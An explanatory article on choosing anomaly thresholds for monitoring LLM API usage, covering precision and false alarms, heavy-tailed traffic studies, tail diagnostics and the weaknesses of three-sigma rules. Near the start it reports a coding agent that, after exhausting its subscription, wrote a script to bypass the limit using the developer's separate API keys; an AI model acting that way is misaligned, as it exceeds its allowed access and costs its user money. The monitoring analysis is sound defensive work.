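# Setting Anomaly Thresholds for AI Usage Monitoring When Traffic Is Heavy-Tailed

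## What a usage threshold does and what a false alarm costs

Companies that sell access to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, track how much each customer uses them. They need this information for billing, and they also use it to look for misuse, because some kinds of misuse take far more traffic than ordinary work. They usually set a threshold, a level of usage above which a customer triggers an alert. Choosing that level is a difficult statistical problem because some legitimate customers use vastly more than the typical one and everyone's usage keeps changing.

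### The parts of a monitor

A usage monitor measures each account's activity over a fixed window of time, such as an hour or a day, and then starts again from zero. An account is whatever unit the provider counts separately, which can be a user, a customer organisation, or an API key (the secret string that identifies a customer's software to the provider). The provider can measure requests (single calls to the model), tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text), or money spent.

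A day's usage can look ordinary by one of these measures and unusual by another. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a case from July 2026 in which a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs on its own) used up its subscription. The agent then wrote a script that bypassed the limit by calling models through the developer's separately billed API keys. One day's bill covered 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, and came to roughly $453. That is only about 80 requests an hour, which is not much for software, but the average request involved some 32,000 tokens, about as much text as a novella. A threshold on requests could easily have missed a day that a threshold on tokens or spend would have caught. The length of the time window also matters, since 1,917 requests in ten minutes would be very heavy traffic.

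The provider compares each new count with a baseline, a statistical description of normal usage. The baseline can come from the account's own past usage or from other accounts' usage. The account's own past works better when someone steals a key and a quiet account turns busy overnight, but an account that opened yesterday has too little history to use.

The provider computes the threshold from the baseline, for instance as the level that only one legitimate account in ten thousand reaches in a day. A count above the threshold raises an alert, and then either a person reviews the account or software acts automatically.

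### Which misuse shows up in the numbers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it takes a great many outputs. Providers routinely distill their own models but forbid competitors to distill them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a prompt, asking the model to act as an expert data analyst, that any user could have sent. Such prompts were recognizable as distillation because variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times.

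Key theft also shows up in usage. The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for illegal access to a language model, most often with stolen credentials. The victim pays for whatever the thief uses. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* reports more than 2 billion tokens passing through a group of proxies (servers that relay other people's requests) that ran on stolen keys. Much of this feeds a resale trade. According to Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, many resellers turn to stolen credentials because they can't make money buying tokens at full price and reselling them at a discount. Thieves who get into a developer's account can also remove its billing limits and switch off its usage alerts, so the provider has good reason to run a monitor that the customer can't disable.

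A usage threshold does not catch a single harmful request, because someone who asks once for help with a weapon uses no more tokens than someone who asks for a recipe. Providers have to look at content instead. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports that the company sent to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against fingerprints of known images and 2,018 from a classifier that recognises new ones. Neither method depends on how much the account uses the service.

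A threshold misses some abuse and also flags plenty of activity that isn't abuse. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper about finding break-ins on computer networks, Axelsson (1999) distinguishes anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect, from policy detection, where someone defines undesirable behaviour in advance. A usage threshold is the simplest kind of anomaly detection, because it contains only a number and no description of abuse. The developer with the runaway agent was, if anything, a victim, but their usage was very unusual that day. A company that moves its customer-service desk onto a model over a weekend will look just as unusual. When US security agencies published advice on spotting distillation in September 2026, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier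 AI Models* (2026) pointed out that rules based on behaviour can mistake a distillation campaign for a large business customer or a benchmarking project, or the reverse.

### Why most alerts can be false

Three measures describe how well a monitor works. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate accounts that trigger an alert in one monitoring period. The detection rate is the share of abusive accounts that trigger one. Precision is the share of alerts that come from abusive accounts. Reviewers notice precision directly because it is the chance that the next case in their queue is real.

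Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and its monitor catches 80 of those. Suppose also that the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, which sounds excellent. There are 999,900 legitimate accounts, so about 1,000 of them raise an alert. The reviewers receive 1,080 alerts, 80 of them real, for a precision of 7%. Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the false alerts drop to about 100, which brings precision to 44%. Written out, with b for the share of accounts that are abusive, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

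precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Real alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 80 | 44% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 80 | 89% |

Catching more of the abusive accounts hardly improves precision. If the monitor caught all 100 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, precision would rise from 7% to 9%. Precision depends almost entirely on how rarely legitimate accounts set off the alarm, because they outnumber abusive ones by ten thousand to one. People tend to overlook this when they judge a test by its accuracy alone, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

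The table slightly overstates the benefit of strict thresholds because it holds the detection rate at 80%. Raising a threshold to reduce false alarms also lets some abusive accounts go undetected. If cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% also reduced the number of abusive accounts caught from 80 to 50, precision would still rise to 33%, but half of the abusive accounts would be missed.

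Axelsson did the same calculation for a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records makes a third of the alarms false. At one per 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. These inputs were assumptions about log records, so the figures don't transfer to AI accounts, but the share of real alarms still depends on how rare the real cases are. Axelsson also expected that a low share of real alarms would quickly teach the person on duty to ignore all of them, which is plausible, but the paper has no measurements to support it.

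The false-alarm rate also applies in every period, so a daily window produces 1,000 false alerts every day. Many of these alerts will fall on the same accounts day after day, because the legitimate accounts closest to the threshold are the heaviest users. If the alerts fell on legitimate accounts at random, a rate of 0.1% a day would flag about 31% of those accounts at least once within a year.

### What a false alarm costs

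False alarms therefore affect the people who rely on the service most. A hobbyist who sends ten requests a day will never reach the threshold, but a company whose product runs on the model may reach it every week. If the provider suspends accounts automatically, the company's product stops working. In the example with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, automatic suspension would cut off twelve or thirteen legitimate customers for every abusive one.

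Milder responses also do damage. In June 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, complained that their usage limits were running out too fast. OpenAI traced some of the complaints to its abuse and fraud prevention systems, which were "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts", and described the impact as limited. The timestamps in Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026) show three days between the first notice and the all-clear. Even limits that work as intended annoy people. In *Beyond rate limits*, Cohen (2026) wrote that a hard stop in OpenAI's own products is frustrating for users who are getting value from them.

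The harm from a false alarm depends on what else the user needs the account for. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer whose Google account was disabled while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Google said its anti-hijacking systems had suspended the account by mistake and that AI usage had nothing to do with it. A usage threshold that wrongly disabled the account would harm the user in the same way, since a Google account can hold someone's email and photos and receive password resets for other services. Google restored the account within a day, after millions of people had seen the developer's post, but most people in that position have only an appeal form. The suspension also hurt Google, because other developers who had not been flagged said they would avoid using its models with their main accounts.

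Public figures only hint at how often providers' usage thresholds produce false alarms. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.45 million by its count in the previous half-year. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over one appeal in ten. These totals cover every ground for a ban, including some unrelated to volume, such as opening an account from an unsupported location, which Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists. They also don't yield a false-alarm rate, because the appeals exclude legitimate users who switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

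### Matching the response to the evidence

An alert with a precision of 7% is a reason to look at an account but a poor reason to close it. A reviewer can add other kinds of evidence, such as whether the prompts repeat, whether the payment details match those of other suspicious accounts, or whether the customer has just launched a product.

A second check can greatly improve precision. If it confirms 80% of the abusive accounts among the example's 1,080 alerts and wrongly implicates 1% of the legitimate ones, 64 abusive accounts and 10 legitimate ones remain, and precision rises from 7% to 86%. This works only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. Adding a token threshold after a request threshold would help much less, because a busy customer is likely to exceed both.

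Stronger evidence can then justify stronger measures. Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among its responses. Google told users, in the statement Sharma reported, that its standard approach to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn first and then disable only that service, not the rest of the Google account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the economics of the same problem in network security, explains that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring signals makes the detection system pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

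But while a case waits in the queue, a thief with a stolen key keeps spending the owner's money. A message to the owner or a temporary spending cap seems better here than suspension or doing nothing, since it inconveniences a legitimate user only slightly and the owner of a stolen key will welcome it.

### From the reviewers' day to a number

The number of alerts a provider can review limits the false-alarm rate it can accept. Suppose a provider employs ten reviewers who can each handle 20 alerts a day, or 200 in total. If 80 of those alerts are real, the team has room for 120 false ones, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.012% across 999,900 legitimate accounts. A real provider would not know the number of real alerts in advance and would have to estimate it from past reviews. It would still set the false-alarm rate from the team's capacity, and the statistician would then find the threshold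 that produces that rate. If the chosen threshold produces a rate of 0.1% instead, about 1,080 alerts arrive each day and the reviewers leave about four out of five unopened.

The required threshold is a quantile, the value below which a given share of the data lies. If 990,000 of a million accounts make fewer than 500 requests a day, then 500 is the 99% quantile. For a false-alarm rate of 0.012%, the threshold is the 99.988% quantile of legitimate usage, which 120 of every million legitimate accounts exceed.

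Estimating a quantile that far out would be fairly easy if large values became rare quickly. Suppose 1,000 accounts make more than 10,000 requests a day, and every further 10,000 requests leaves a tenth as many accounts. Under this exponential decline, 100 accounts exceed 20,000 and one exceeds 40,000. A distribution has a heavy tail when its large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential. For example, if each doubling of the level leaves a quarter of the accounts, then 250 exceed 20,000, about 62 exceed 40,000, and 10 exceed 100,000, where the exponential rule would leave almost none. A model with the wrong kind of tail can fit ordinary accounts well and still be very wrong about the few that matter for the threshold.

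Usage is also nonstationary, meaning its distribution changes over time. Suppose the provider finds the right threshold in spring, when 120 legitimate accounts exceed it each day, and in summer releases a coding agent that doubles everyone's usage. In the heavy tail just described, doubling all usage puts four times as many accounts above any fixed high level. The same threshold now flags 480 legitimate accounts a day, but the ten reviewers can still handle only 200 alerts.

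## How LLM traffic is distributed and how it changes

The heavy tail in that example was invented, but real LLM traffic is also very uneven. Several companies have published records of their traffic, mostly to help engineers decide how many chips to run and how to divide requests among them. Those engineers care about the total load, so their studies cover the length and timing of requests more than how much each account uses.

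### How unevenly accounts use a service

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service. For one small model, it split two days of traffic by client, which can be a single user or an application with many users behind it. Of the 2,412 clients, 29 sent 90% of the requests. On a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, 10 of 25,913 clients sent half the requests. Xiang and colleagues call the reasoning model's traffic less skewed, and its top clients do send a smaller share, but those 10 are only 0.04% of its clients.

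The largest record, by number of requests, comes from Chutes, a platform where users can call public models or deploy their own. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, released a year of its traffic, with 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. The average is about 19,400 requests per user, but hardly any users were close to that average. Most sent relatively few requests to a handful of models, while a small group sent a great many to a wide range of models. Nixon and colleagues suspect that these heavy users are automated applications, proxy services or agents.

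Usage seems to be less skewed where each account belongs to one person. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, the top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks (Hollick, *The asymmetry of token consumption*). *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) covers 2,635 users of a tool for searching patient records. The 20% who ran the most tasks per active day generated 60.5% of the model costs. The tail therefore depends partly on what the provider counts as an account, because counting organisations instead of employees combines many moderate accounts into a few enormous ones.

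Agents let a single person generate far more traffic than they could by typing. Hollick found that 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users had opened a new agent chat while another agent was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for its subscribers, it mentioned customers who ran its coding agent around the clock, including one who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic called such uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them, so even an account with extreme usage can be legitimate.

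### Busy accounts, long requests and bursts

Some accounts use LLMs far more than others, some requests are far longer than others, and requests bunch together in time. People often call LLM traffic heavy-tailed or bursty without specifying which of these they mean, but each can occur without the others. A translator might submit a whole novel in one request and send nothing else that day. A company that sends 1,440 short requests in ten minutes every night produces a burst of 144 a minute, but its daily total is the same as a website's that sends one request a minute.

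A threshold's unit and time window determine which measure of traffic it responds to, so a distribution fitted to one measure can't be used for another.

Most published fits concern the lengths of inputs and outputs. Xiang and colleagues found that the lengths of inputs to general-purpose models fit a mixture of a Pareto distribution, which is a power law that starts at some minimum value, and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Output lengths mostly fit an exponential distribution, which means that the expected number of remaining tokens is the same after a model has written 500 tokens as it was at the start.

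Other studies found different shapes for the inputs. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests on a global marketplace for models and chose a lognormal alone. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) had used the Zipf distribution, another power law, for 10.31 million requests collected over 213 days from a regional provider with just over 3,000 users. Inputs were much longer in *FineServe* than in *BurstGPT*, so some of the disagreement may come from real changes in how people use models.

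None of these fits measure how much each account uses. If output lengths are exponentially distributed, extremely long outputs are rare, but an account can still generate a million outputs of ordinary length.

The coefficient of variation measures burstiness. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. Requests that arrive independently at a steady rate give a value of 1, and bunching gives a higher one. Xiang and colleagues often found values above 1 on general-purpose models. On reasoning models the value stayed close to 1 or below it, partly because follow-up questions in a conversation arrive at a human pace. At Chutes, roughly half of repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, which is much too fast for a person.

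Zhang and colleagues found that the busiest 5% of seconds in an hour carried about 9.5% of requests in the steadiest group of models and up to 18% at times in the burstiest, compared with 5% if traffic were perfectly even. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) examined four sets of production traffic and found that the set of models in use changed between 54 and 766 times an hour. Both studies describe bursts in the traffic to a model. An individual account probably has sharper bursts, because adding up many accounts smooths the total. A provider that wants a one-minute threshold therefore has to measure one-minute counts rather than divide a daily threshold by 1,440.

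### How the traffic changes

Much of the change in traffic is regular. Chutes traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. At the regional provider that Wang and colleagues studied, chat traffic followed working hours, but traffic from software calling the models directly came in irregular bursts. Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests, which they attributed to having customers all over the world. Individual customers may still have had daily cycles, since those of customers in Asia and America can cancel out in the total. An hourly threshold for individual accounts may therefore need to allow for a cycle that the total doesn't show.

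Slower changes are harder to anticipate. Daily requests at Chutes grew through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and then declined into early 2026. Newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen also replaced early DeepSeek models as the leading ones. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that older versions were still in use after their successors came out, perhaps because customers had already tested their software with the older versions.

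The median output at Chutes shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred, while the median input stayed in the thousands. A threshold on output tokens set at the start of that year would have been much looser by the end, because an account would have needed several times as many typical requests to reach it. Shorter outputs would not have affected a threshold on the number of requests.

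The overall distribution can shift even when no customer changes the kind of request it sends. In Alibaba's traffic, the average input length varied by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day, and the average output length by up to 1.46. Xiang and colleagues traced such shifts to a few top clients. One large client sent shorter inputs than average, and when it became busier in the early morning, the model's overall average input length fell. The top clients were fairly stable in most respects, including request length, but they varied in how many requests they sent, which is what a usage monitor tracks.

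The gap between heavy and typical users can also widen. *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) reports data from OpenAI on its business customers. In January 2026, firms in the top 10% used 2.6 times as many output tokens per user as the median firm, and by June they used 8.3 times as many. Because usage grew faster at the top firms than at the median firm, a provider could not have kept up with the top firms by multiplying its old threshold by the growth in typical usage.

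Usage changes fastest at the very top of the distribution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's top user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, compared with about 100,000 for the top user a little over six years earlier. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) calls this a million-fold increase. The comparison covers only two users, so it can't show how the rest of the tail changed, but nobody could have predicted the later figure from the earlier one.

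### An invented population for comparing thresholds

Comparing ways to set a threshold is easiest when the right answer is known, which it never is for real accounts. The test population is an invented set of accounts whose daily requests follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 100 and a tail exponent, alpha, of 2.5. The share of accounts that make more than x requests in a day is

P(X > x) = (x / 100)^(−2.5)

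for any x of at least 100. The exponent sets how quickly large accounts become rare. Here each doubling of the level leaves about 18% of the accounts, whereas an alpha of 2 would leave 25%. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail.

| Property of the test population | Requests per day |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 100 |
| Median | 132 |
| Mean | 167 |
| Standard deviation | 149 |
| Level that 1 account in 10,000 exceeds | 3,981 |

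Half the accounts make between 100 and 132 requests, but about 100 in every million make more than 3,981. A method with a target false-alarm rate of 0.01% should set the threshold at 3,981 requests, and any error in its threshold is easy to measure.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any provider. Real services have many accounts that make only a few requests a day, and their heaviest accounts probably make a larger share of requests than these do. In a Pareto distribution, the top fraction p of accounts makes a share p^(1 − 1/alpha) of all requests. With an alpha of 2.5, the top tenth makes 25%. At Cursor, the top tenth used two-thirds of the tokens, which would require an alpha of about 1.2.

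An alpha of 2.5 has the practical advantage of giving the Pareto distribution a finite standard deviation. When alpha is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite, so a threshold based on it has no stable value. The test population is therefore a fairly easy case for the simpler methods.

### Why a lognormal is not a power law

The lognormal is not a power-law distribution, though Xiang and colleagues describe both it and the Pareto as power laws. Both have heavy tails, but in a power law, the fraction of accounts above a given level that are also above twice that level is the same at every level. In a lognormal, that fraction shrinks as the level rises, so very large values eventually become much rarer than under any power law.

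The mistake does little harm in *ServeGen*, whose purpose is to generate artificial traffic that resembles the traffic already observed. It matters for anyone who extends the curve beyond the data. Suppose a provider has reliable figures for the levels that 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 accounts exceed in the test population, and fits a lognormal that matches both. Between those two levels the curves never differ by more than about 3%. Beyond them they separate:

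| Share of accounts above the level | Power law (the test population) | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 631 | 631 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,585 | 1,585 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,981 | about 3,380 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | about 6,530 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 25,119 | about 11,800 |

If the provider wants 1 false alarm per 100,000 accounts and assumes usage is lognormal, it will set the threshold at 6,530. If usage actually follows a power law, about 2.9 accounts in every 100,000 will exceed that level, so reviewers will get almost three times the alerts they expected. If the provider assumes a power law but usage is actually lognormal, it will set the threshold at 10,000 instead of 6,530 and miss abusive accounts between the two levels.

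*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the standard work on testing for power laws, gives the same warning about earthquakes and meteor impacts. Two curves can be indistinguishable over the range of the data but give enormously different predictions for rarer events.

### How to diagnose a tail

The simplest check is a survival plot, which shows the share of accounts above each usage level, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with a slope of minus alpha, a lognormal bends downwards, and an exponential bends downwards much faster.

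Small samples make this plot unreliable. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Fitting a line by eye or by least squares can also give a badly wrong slope, especially on a histogram. In one of their tests, with 10,000 simulated values and a true alpha of 1.5, a line fitted to the histogram gave an alpha of 0.39 with a stated error of only 0.05. (They quote the exponent of the probability density, which is alpha plus 1, so their figures are 2.5 and 1.39.) A line fitted to the survival plot gave a much closer estimate.

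A mean-excess plot shows, for each level, how far the accounts above that level exceed it on average. In a Pareto distribution this average is the level divided by alpha − 1, so it rises in a straight line. In the test population, accounts above 300 requests exceed that level by 200 on average, and accounts above 3,000 exceed it by 2,000. In an exponential distribution the line is flat. As *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) explains, analysts use the plot to check whether data fit the generalized Pareto distribution, a broader family that extreme-value methods rely on.

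The mean-excess plot works only if the distribution has a finite mean, which a power law lacks when alpha is 1 or less. Even when alpha is somewhat higher, a single huge account can move the right-hand end of the plot a long way. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) considers the mean-excess plot of limited value for heavy tails and proposes an alternative that doesn't need a finite mean. The alternative plot is roughly flat where the tail follows a Pareto distribution, and the analyst can read alpha from its height.

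To put a number on the tail, analysts commonly use the Hill estimator. They choose a level x_min where the tail begins, take the n accounts above it, and calculate

alpha = n / [ln(x₁ / x_min) + ln(x₂ / x_min) + … + ln(xₙ / x_min)]

where x₁ to xₙ are the usage counts of those accounts. If the accounts lie far above x_min, the logarithms are large and alpha comes out small, which indicates a heavy tail. Take four accounts with 1,200, 1,500, 2,000 and 4,000 requests and an x_min of 1,000. The logarithms add up to 2.67, so alpha is 4 / 2.67, or 1.5.

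The standard error is roughly alpha divided by the square root of n, which is 0.75 here, so four accounts are far too few. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50. In a test population of a million, about 1,000 accounts exceed 1,585 requests, and an estimate from those accounts would have a standard error of about 0.08.

The estimate also depends on x_min. Setting it too low includes ordinary accounts that don't follow a power law, while setting it too high leaves few accounts to estimate from. Clauset and colleagues choose the x_min that minimizes the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the data above it and the fitted power law. In their simulations, this method worked well when the tail had about 1,000 or more values, and choosing an x_min that was too low distorted the estimate more than choosing one that was too high.

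The Hill estimator produces an alpha for any data, including data that don't follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore add two tests. In the first, the analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted power law, fits each one again, and counts how many match their own fit worse than the real data match theirs. If 10% or fewer do, the analyst rejects the power law. In the second, the analyst fits a rival such as the lognormal to the same tail and compares how probable each distribution makes the data:

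R = sum over accounts of [ln p(x) under the power law − ln p(x) under the lognormal]

A positive R favours the power law, and a negative R favours the lognormal. Because chance alone can make R positive or negative, the analyst also calculates how far from zero chance could easily move it, and draws no conclusion if R is within that range.

This second test is often inconclusive. Of the 24 data sets that Clauset and colleagues examined, 17 were consistent with a power law, but they could rule out the lognormal in only one. More data help up to a point. In a simulation in *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012), lognormal samples were no longer mistaken for a power law once they had more than about 300 values. But real data never match a simple formula exactly, so with a very large sample a strict test will reject every candidate. Xiang and colleagues had this problem with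 the gaps between requests, and instead looked for the distribution that fitted least badly.

The best-fitting distribution can also change with the period studied. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined the number of comments per post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The tail was consistent with a clean power law during the launch phase, but a lognormal fitted better over the whole period. A provider that tests the tail of its usage data only once could likewise choose a distribution that doesn't hold over a longer period, although comment counts are not a measure of usage.

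### What is known about usage per account

None of the traffic studies reports a tail exponent for usage per account. The nearest equivalent may be an AT&T data set of the number of calls each of 51 million customers received in one day. The mean was 3.9 calls, the standard deviation 179 and the maximum 375,746. Clauset and colleagues, who analyzed the data, estimated an alpha of 1.09, which implies a much heavier tail than the test population's.

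The shape of the tail was uncertain even with data on 51 million customers. The power law passed the first test, but comparison with other distributions favoured the lognormal and strongly favoured a power law with a cutoff, which falls away faster at the very top. The start of the tail was also uncertain, at 120 calls plus or minus 49. LLM usage might well have a cutoff too, since providers limit how many requests an account can send.

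Someone could estimate alpha for LLM accounts from the Chutes trace, because the public version includes an anonymised user ID and a timestamp for every request. They could count each user's requests per day, apply the Hill estimator and the likelihood comparison, and repeat this for each month to see whether alpha changes. The result might not apply to a provider with different customers. The tail might also look lighter than it is, since Nixon and colleagues suspect that some Chutes customers spread their traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits.

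## Thresholds from the mean and standard deviation

The most familiar way to set a threshold ignores the shape of the tail. It needs only the mean of the baseline data and their standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean:

threshold = mean + k × standard deviation

Most people set k to 3 and call this the three-sigma rule, because sigma is the usual symbol for the standard deviation. A value's z-score is how many standard deviations it is above the mean, so the rule flags any account with a z-score above 3.

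Setting k to 3 gives a known false-alarm rate only if usage follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. As Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) note in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a normally distributed value has a 0.135% chance of lying three or more standard deviations above the mean. The often-quoted 0.27% also includes values at least that far below the mean, but a usage monitor can ignore unusually quiet accounts. A million legitimate accounts would therefore produce 1,350 false alarms a day. A provider that wanted only 100 would set k to 3.72.

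The rule is popular partly because it takes little computation and memory. A program can store the number of values so far, their sum and the sum of their squares, and update all three as each new value arrives. The mean is the sum divided by the number of values. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. A version that gives recent days more weight needs no more memory. The rule is also easy to explain to a customer who wants to know why their account triggered an alert.

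This method can be applied to any numeric metric. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, a guide to Amazon's monitoring service, gives a one-line formula that adds three standard deviations to the median of the past hour's values, and suggests similar formulas for processor load, response times and error counts.

llmtrace, a proxy that relays calls to language models, applies the rule to each tenant, meaning each customer who shares the proxy. It records the cost, tokens and response time of every request, along with the number of requests in the past minute, and compares each figure with the same tenant's recent ones. Checks begin once it has ten earlier values. The test configuration keeps the latest 100 values and sets k to 3. With those settings, the program logs a finding at three standard deviations but requires an alert only at five. The whole feature is off by default.

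Because llmtrace checks every request, a tenant that sends 1,000 requests a day would produce one or two false findings a day on cost alone, even if its costs were normally distributed.

### The rule on the test population

The test population, the invented set of accounts with a power-law tail, has a mean of 167 requests a day and a standard deviation of 149. The three-sigma threshold is therefore 614 requests. About 1.07% of legitimate accounts exceed it, eight times the rate for a normal distribution.

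| k | Threshold (requests per day) | Accounts flagged per million if usage were normal | Accounts flagged per million in the test population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 465 | 22,750 | 21,500 |
| 3 | 614 | 1,350 | 10,700 |
| 3.72 | 721 | 100 | 7,160 |
| 4 | 763 | 32 | 6,220 |
| 5 | 912 | 0.3 | 3,980 |

The rule's error grows as k rises, because the normal curve falls much faster than the power law. The rule looks accurate at two standard deviations, so a provider that tested it only there would miss this error. Even at five standard deviations, the ten reviewers in the earlier example would receive almost 4,000 alerts a day, and they could handle only 200.

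One account in 10,000 exceeds 3,981 requests, which is about 25.6 standard deviations above the mean. A provider could set k to 25.6 and get the right threshold, but it would have to know that level first, and then it wouldn't need the mean or the standard deviation.

AWS's version, which uses the median in place of the mean, does slightly worse here. The median is 132, so the threshold drops to 579 and flags 1.24% of accounts.

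### A guarantee for any finite variance

Cantelli's inequality limits how badly the rule can fail. For any distribution with a finite variance, the share of values at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most

1 / (1 + k²)

At most 1 / (1 + k²) of accounts can have a z-score of k or more, so the limit for k = 3 is 10%. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) give a short proof in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type*. Let Z be an account's z-score. Across all accounts, Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average of (1 + kZ)² is 1 + k². For every account with a z-score of k or more, (1 + kZ)² is at least (1 + k²)². If such accounts made up more than 1 / (1 + k²) of the total, they alone would push the average above 1 + k².

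Some distributions reach the limit. Suppose 90% of accounts make 100 requests a day and 10% make 200. The mean is 110 and the standard deviation is 30, so 10% of accounts are exactly at the three-sigma threshold of 200.

Real usage is unlikely to look like that. If the distribution is unimodal (has a single peak), the limit falls to four-ninths of Cantelli's, or about 4.4% for k = 3. The test population is unimodal, with its peak at the minimum of 100 requests, and its 1.07% is well below both limits.

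A provider could also start from the false-alarm rate it wants, f, and work out a k that guarantees it. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, use both inequalities this way to limit the estimated losses on an investment. The formulas are

k = √(1/f − 1) for any distribution with finite variance

k = √(4/(9f) − 1) for a unimodal one, if f is no more than 1/6

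For a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the first formula gives a k of almost exactly 100. In the test population that puts the threshold at about 15,070 requests, which only three or four accounts in a million exceed. The guarantee holds, but an abusive account could send nearly four times the necessary threshold of 3,981 requests without being flagged. The unimodal formula gives a threshold of about 10,100, which is still more than twice as high as necessary.

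Mercadier and Strobel found that the unimodal limit is also conservative for financial data. They compared it with the worst 1% of daily returns on the shares of 1,748 firms, using moving windows of 60 and 260 days. In more than 21 million comparisons, the observed loss never exceeded the limit. That is reassuring for a bank that wants to hold enough capital, but a usage monitor with a threshold that high would miss a lot of misuse.

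### When the standard deviation never settles

Cantelli's inequality doesn't apply to a power law with an alpha of 2 or less, because the variance is infinite. The variance depends on the average of the squared values. Each doubling of the usage level multiplies the square by 4 and divides the number of accounts above that level by 2 to the power alpha. If alpha is less than 2, that number falls by a factor of less than 4, so each doubling adds more to the average square than the one before. If alpha is exactly 2, each doubling adds the same amount, so the average square grows without limit in both cases.

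Software will still calculate a standard deviation without an error, because any finite set of numbers has a finite one. But in a large sample, that standard deviation grows roughly as the number of accounts to the power (1/alpha − 1/2). Take an alpha of 1.2, the value that would match the share of tokens used by Cursor's heaviest tenth of users. A thousand times as many accounts then give a standard deviation about ten times as large, which raises the threshold even if no customer has changed their behaviour.

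A single account can also raise the variance substantially. In the AT&T call data that Clauset and colleagues analysed, one customer out of 51 million received enough calls in a day to account for about 9% of the variance.

Estimates can be unstable even when the variance is finite. Suppose a provider computes its baseline from 1,000 accounts whose mean and standard deviation match the test population's. Adding one account with 10,000 requests raises the three-sigma threshold from 614 to about 1,210. A random sample of 1,000 accounts from the test population has about a 1% chance of including one that large.

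### Why ten points can never contain an outlier

A different problem appears when the baseline is small and includes the value being tested. An extreme value raises the mean and the standard deviation, which lowers its own z-score. Among n values, the largest possible z-score is

(n − 1) / √n

In a set of ten values, none can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, so a three-sigma rule can never flag any of them. With eleven values the limit is 3.02, which is just enough. A monitor that compares today's usage with a ten-day baseline that includes today would not flag an account that went from 100 requests a day to 100 million.

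The limit follows from applying Cantelli's inequality to the sample itself. Each value makes up 1/n of the sample, so its z-score can't exceed √(n − 1) if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n. The usual sample formula divides by n − 1 instead, which makes the standard deviation slightly larger and lowers the limit to the figure above.

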